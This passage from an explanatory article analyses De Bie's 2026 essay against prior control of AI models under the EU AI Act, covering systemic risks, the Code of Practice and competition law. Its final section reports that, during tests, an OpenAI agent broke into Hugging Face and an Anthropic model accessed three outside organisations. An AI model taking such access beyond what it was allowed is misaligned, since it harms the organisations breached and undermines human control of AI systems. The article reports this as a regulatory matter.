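The part on the current state of AI covers whether artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people at most intellectual work, is "around the corner". One heading reads "The length of tasks AI can do is doubling every 7 months". This matches a trend published in March 2025 by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. METR measures tasks by how long they take a skilled person, and estimates the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. For the best model at the time, this was about an hour. Three more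 doublings would bring it to eight hours by December 2026, and the strongest models now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Progress has therefore roughly matched the trend or exceeded it.

Other headings mention "the jagged frontier of AI", a common phrase for its uneven abilities, and describe AI as "useful in some jobs, not in others". The test by Fettach and De Bie later gave a small example of this unevenness. LLMs that came fairly close to the annotators in naming an article's triggers were far worse than them at locating the passages.

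De Bie then sorted the challenges and opportunities into business innovation, technology, malicious use and unintended harm. A business slide on AI agents, with Cedric De Boom's name on it, contrasts faster delivery and wider access with hidden costs, dependence on suppliers and hard-to-trace errors. The technology category includes "The most formidable challenge of all: 'safe' AI", with press cuttings from May 2023.

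On malicious use, where someone deliberately uses AI to do harm, the slides cover cyberdefence and "safeguarding information integrity", the subject of VIGILIA. Unintended harm can occur when, for example, a recruitment tool learns to overlook women. This part covers European rules, including the AI Act, and ends with the heading "AI safety research is in its infancy".

De Bie answered the question "Is there an AI bubble?" with "AI is not monolithic, so it depends". He distinguished between AI applications, inference (running finished models) and the training of new models. An investor could lose money on one of these while another does well.

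On his last slide, De Bie equates the future of AI with the future of humanity and makes "two special requests" of the audience. He contrasts "anthropomorphic AI", or AI made to seem human, with "economic impact", and "centralizing power and control" with "empowering normal people". He presumably wanted his listeners to choose the second of each pair. But anthropomorphic AI and economic impact cannot always be separated. The voice-based career coach he had shown earlier in the lecture is meant to help people find work by talking with them much as a human coach would.

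## The case against prior control of AI models, 2026

The worry about centralised power on De Bie's last slide also runs through his March 2026 essay, where he argues that the European Union should loosen its control of AI models and tighten its control of the companies that dominate the market. He makes much of this case by asking questions, so it reads more as a challenge to lawmakers than as a finished proposal.

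### From Milton to the AI Act

The essay begins with *Areopagitica* (1644), in which the poet John Milton appealed to the English Parliament to defend the freedom of the press. A year earlier, Parliament had passed the Licensing Order, which barred anyone from printing or selling a book, pamphlet or article without the authorities' prior approval. De Bie takes two arguments from Milton. Licensing would not work, because unwelcome information spreads by word of mouth and underground channels unless the state controls every form of social activity. It would also do harm, because the search for truth is incompatible with a government monopoly.

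De Bie then cites Article 11 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, which protects freedom of expression and information. He stresses "and information", since a right to speak is "an empty shell" if others may not listen. This matters for AI because people who read a chatbot's answers have a right to receive information, even though the chatbot itself has no right to free speech.

De Bie then compares China, the United States and Europe. China does not allow AI to contradict socialist values. In the United States, President Trump has decided that the federal government may buy only AI systems that are "neutral" and not "woke". Europe's approach looks subtler. The AI Act requires providers of large models to identify and reduce "systemic risks" before release, but De Bie considers this term so broad and ill-defined that the European Commission, the EU's executive, could use it as "a convenient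 catch-all" to guide information in the "right" direction.

The comparison covers three very different measures. The Chinese rule forbids a viewpoint, whoever the user is. The American rule, as De Bie describes it, limits only what the federal government buys. The European duty doesn't specify a viewpoint, so his objection has to rest on how officials might use it.

De Bie proposes instead that developers get as much freedom as possible within existing, clearly defined legal limits, and that lawmakers strengthen the laws that break up monopolies and oligopolies, as they have done "with some success" in the media. He does not oppose regulation as such. He accepts that something must be done about generative AI, and calls Europe's wish to act understandable and even necessary for its sovereignty.

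De Bie had made the same proposal a week earlier, in his one known press remark on regulation. He told Dolan that journalism cannot be value-neutral either, and that liberal democracies responded by protecting the freedom of the press. He suggested that they should perhaps now work towards "freedom of AI", with rules that guarantee freedom and prevent monopolies instead of imposing ideological limits on AI systems. The proposal follows from his view that nobody can define neutrality, because a government that demands neutral AI would have to choose a definition.

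### Does a developer need a licence?

The AI Act regulates general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks, separately from products such as recruitment software. The duties De Bie criticises apply only to the most capable of these models. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, July 2025) explains how a developer can meet them. The Code is voluntary, but it is the most detailed guide to what the law requires before a release.

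A developer that signs the Code first writes a framework describing how it will assess risks and which risks it will accept. It must settle the framework at least two weeks before release and send it to the Commission's AI Office within five business days. It then identifies the model's systemic risks, tests the model, and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be. If the risks are unacceptable by its own criteria, it must add safeguards and assess the model again before going ahead. Finally, it sends the AI Office a report justifying its decision.

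The report is due by the day of release, but the developer may deliver it up to 15 business days late if the AI Office believes it is acting in good faith and receives a shorter interim version without delay. Under the Code, the developer decides whether to release the model and does not need the AI Office's approval, whereas Milton's licenser could stop a book by withholding permission. De Bie's phrase "a far-reaching licensing regime" is therefore wrong as a description of these rules. His other phrase, "prior control", is closer, since the developer must carry out the checks in advance.

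Another part of the AI Act comes closer to a licence, requiring an outside body to assess some high-risk systems before they go on sale. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July, makes the Commission responsible for these assessments when the AI Office supervises the system. Among the uses the Act itself lists as high-risk, outside assessment currently applies only to biometric systems, such as face recognition, which have little to do with the political information De Bie is worried about.

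De Bie could reply that a government can restrict speech without a licenser. A developer that risks a large fine may make its chatbot refuse any topic that could cause trouble, even a lawful one. The Code also lets officials see such choices closely, because the report must describe the principles the model should follow, list the topics on which it should refuse instructions, and include the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation starts. An official who disliked the list could put pressure on the developer without issuing a ban.

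The same list of refused topics would help anyone trying to expose censorship, but the public may never see it. Developers only have to publish a summary of the report, and only where this helps to assess or reduce systemic risks. According to Dolan, the Ghent researchers want regulators to focus on transparency. Publishing the refused topics would serve that aim and make quiet pressure from officials easier to notice.

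Milton's position also leaves room for regulation after release, since he accepted in *Areopagitica* that the authorities could suppress a harmful book once it had appeared. The Commission's power to investigate and fine a developer for a model already on the market is closer to such suppression than to the Licensing Order.

### Weapons, cyberattacks and speech

Developers that follow the Code must always assess four risks, whatever their model is for.

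| Risk | What the developer must consider | Connection with speech |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm | Whether the model makes attacks or accidents much easier or more damaging | The model may have to withhold technical instructions |
| Loss of control | Whether people could become unable to direct, change or shut down the model | Almost none |
| Cyber offence | Whether the model enables large, sophisticated attacks, for example by finding software flaws automatically | The model may have to withhold code or technical help |
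| Harmful manipulation | Whether the model could distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers | Direct |

Only the last of these is mainly about influencing opinion. The Commission's own examples are also mostly about other risks. In a press release quoted by ASIS International, an association of security professionals, it mentioned chemical and biological weapons, loss of control, and risks to safety and fundamental rights.

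De Bie's essay mentions none of the first three risks. It describes systemic risk as covering public health, public safety and society as a whole, but discusses only information. That is a serious gap, because Milton's arguments fit the other risks badly. Someone can answer a false pamphlet with a better one, but cannot answer a released virus that way. The argument that forbidden information leaks anyway has some force for weapons instructions too. But a model that corrects a would-be attacker's mistakes provides more help than a leaked document does, and a developer can prevent that help even without being able to suppress the document.

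De Bie knew about these dangers, since his December slides cover cyberdefence and safe AI. He could argue for free information and still accept strict tests for weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, but the essay does not separate the two issues.

The Code does address speech outside the table. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that developers must also look for other systemic risks, including risks to public health, safety and fundamental rights. The Code's examples include hateful, radicalising and "false" content, risks to freedom of expression and information, and risks from concentrated power. A developer that trained its chatbot to suppress lawful political views could therefore itself create a systemic risk. De Bie does not mention that the category also covers such suppression.

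### How vague is "systemic risk"?

De Bie's summary of "systemic risk" leaves out most of the legal definition, under which a danger to society is not enough on its own. Article 3(65) of the AI Act requires the risk to be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models. It must have a significant impact on the EU market, through the models' reach or through actual or foreseeable harm to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale to the products and services that use the models.

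These conditions exclude a lot. In the experiment by Goldstein and colleagues, even the old GPT-3 produced propaganda almost as persuasive as real propaganda. A developer could therefore argue that false articles are not a risk specific to today's most advanced models.

However, the definition leaves unclear whether a developer must act in the cases De Bie cares about. Suppose a popular chatbot describes one party's candidates more warmly than another's during an election. The chatbot reaches many people, its answers can spread through every application built on the model, and the Code lists democratic processes among the things at risk. But a much weaker model could also favour a party, so the risk may not be specific to advanced capabilities.

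The Code does not remove the doubt. Its glossary defines "deception" but not "false content", and where the list of risks is unclear, signatories are supposed to interpret it in good faith. Harmful manipulation is also hard to measure. The developer must define measurable levels of danger for each of the four fixed risks. This is feasible for cyberattacks, where testers can see whether a model breaks into a system, but measuring the "strategic distortion" of beliefs requires first deciding which persuasion is legitimate. De Bie's own group met this difficulty on a small scale when its two trained annotators disagreed widely about negativity bias.

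A developer also cannot be sure that it complies with the law by following the Code. The Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer* reproduces the warning that adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance, and the Omnibus confirms that such codes have "limited legal effect". The short list of four risks therefore gives developers only limited reassurance, because the broad definition remains the law.

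The charge of vagueness is well founded for manipulation, false content and harm to society as a whole, but weak for weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, which the Code describes fairly concretely. Lawmakers could answer much of De Bie's objection by narrowing the first three categories and leaving the others unchanged.

### Could competition law do the work?

De Bie thinks control of AI models would damage people's access to many different voices, and he wants competition to protect that access. He does not say which media laws he would take as an example. The choice matters because limits on media ownership can be designed specifically to protect a diversity of voices, while EU competition law mainly stops companies from abusing a dominant position or merging in ways that harm competition. It does not forbid a company to become dominant by making a better product.

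Breaking up a developer would not necessarily produce the diversity of viewpoints De Bie wants either, because the number of companies is a poor measure of it. If a court split a dominant AI company in two and gave each half a copy of its model, users would have two suppliers with the same ideological stance, at least until the copies diverged. More competitors might also train on much the same data and aim at the same typical customer. Conversely, the Ghent study found clear differences between Google's Gemini and Musk's Grok without any break-up.

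Competition rules could help in a more modest way. They could stop a company from making its own chatbot the only convenient choice on a phone or in office software, and so make it easier to switch. Users would also need to know how the models differ, which they can learn from studies like De Bie's.

He has a point that the AI Act does little about market power. At a 2024 panel reported by the University of Groningen, the legal scholar Michael Veale criticised the Act for treating AI as a product, which in his view overlooks large platform companies such as Microsoft, Google and Meta. The Act's rules for general-purpose models do apply to large developers, but they cover whether a model is dangerous, so a developer can pass every test while gaining control of the market.

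Competition does not protect people from dangerous AI capabilities. A model that helps people make a biological weapon is no safer when five companies sell similar models, and companies may shorten their tests to keep up with rivals. De Bie's essay leaves such cases to "existing" legal limits. Laws against hacking and weapons mostly punish people after they have acted, so they cannot replace tests that might prevent an irreversible attack.

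### Freedom of the press and "freedom of AI"

The comparison with journalism works well in one respect, because a developer, like an editor, decides what its product emphasises, and a government that corrected those decisions would be imposing its own. The comparison also becomes more relevant as people increasingly look for information in chatbots instead of search engines. *Christian Katzenbach on ChatGPT and rule-based control of AI* (2025), from ZeMKI, a media research centre in Bremen, describes this shift and raises the question of who then decides on content and its relevance.

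A newspaper, though, gives all its readers the same article, so rivals can criticise it and a person it defames can sue the publisher. Press freedom relies on this public scrutiny as well as on the absence of a censor. A chatbot answers each user privately and may adapt to that user's politics, so an outsider cannot easily see what it has told millions of people. "Freedom of AI" would need some equivalent to public scrutiny, such as access for independent researchers. The Code already asks developers to give outside evaluators free access to their models, but De Bie's call for lighter regulation of models could put this duty at risk.

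The small number of very large developers is the harder problem. Press freedom protects publishers largely for the benefit of readers, who can compare many of them. If a few companies answer most questions, the same protection gives them great power over what people read. De Bie anticipates this, since preventing monopolies is half of his proposal. But the other half, removing prior controls, could take effect sooner. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, can remove a duty for every developer with one amendment, while competition cases often take years. If they removed the controls first, the public would face the concentrated power he warns about with fewer ways to check it.

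### "Watering things down"

Three months before the essay, De Bie briefly outlined European rules to an audience of IT professionals. His slides cover the EU's 2019 ethics guidelines, the AI Act's classification by risk and its separate treatment of general-purpose models, with "systemic risks" highlighted in quotation marks. The next slide, headed "Watering things down", lists the Digital Omnibus, then still a proposal, with "targeted simplifications" and "many additional guidelines".

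People usually say a law has been watered down when they regret it, and the next slide notes how young AI safety research is. In March, however, De Bie asked whether models should have less strict rules. He may have changed his mind, or used the phrase neutrally or ironically. The two positions can also be compatible, because someone can want strict rules for recruitment software and lenient ones for what chatbots say. Without the spoken explanation, the slide heading doesn't show which of these is right.

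The Omnibus, which the EU adopted on 8 July 2026, mostly loosens the rules for high-risk AI systems. Developers of systems for listed uses, such as recruitment, now have until 2 December 2027 to comply, 16 months longer than before. Developers of AI in regulated products have until 2 August 2028. According to *Tijdlijn AI Act* (2026), a guide from the Flemish knowledge centre Kenniscentrum Data & Maatschappij, companies must now support their employees' understanding of AI but no longer have to guarantee a sufficient level of it. The Omnibus also extends the permission to process sensitive data for correcting bias, under strict conditions, to all AI systems and models. This eases one of the legal obstacles Buyl and De Bie described in 2022.

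The law's preamble lists no change to the duties on systemic risk, which the essay attacks. The Omnibus also gives the AI Office more authority. Besides the models themselves, the office will supervise many AI systems that companies build on their own models, as well as AI built into very large online platforms and search engines. This gives anyone who shares De Bie's fear of central control over information more reason for concern.

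The same law shows that the EU can write narrow rules about content, but the Code sets no comparable boundaries for "false content". Since 2 December 2026, the law has banned AI systems that generate realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, or sexual abuse material involving children. The ban on intimate images excludes cartoonish depictions. Developers of general systems that could be misused in this way must take "reasonable and adequate" precautions. Lawmakers acknowledged that the bans interfere with freedom of expression and information, and explained why they considered the interference proportionate.

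### The first use of the Commission's powers

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models and can fine companies up to 3% of their yearly sales. Its first major case concerns security incidents during tests in the summer and has little to do with opinions. An OpenAI agent, a model that can carry out tasks by itself, broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model gained access to three outside organisations.

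The AI Office judged that the documents OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered were insufficient and sent both companies requests for information. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) quotes Commission vice-president Henna Virkkunen as saying that the requests concern security, external evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models. On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that formal investigations could open that month or in January. The Commission said only that it was assessing the companies' answers (Stanciuc, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, 2026).

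This is weak evidence against De Bie's prediction. The Commission has started with cyberattacks and human control, the risks his essay leaves out, and has not told either company what its chatbot may say about politics. But this is only one case in four months, and it cannot show how officials would act after an election full of AI-generated falsehoods.

The case also raises a different uncertainty from the one De Bie identified, which is whether the AI Act applies at all. The Act exempts research, and both break-ins happened during testing. Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, reports that lawyers disagree on the question. People familiar with the plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. If the Act does not apply, Europe's rules would be weakest before a model is published. These models caused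 harm at that stage, so De Bie's comparison with printing offers no help.
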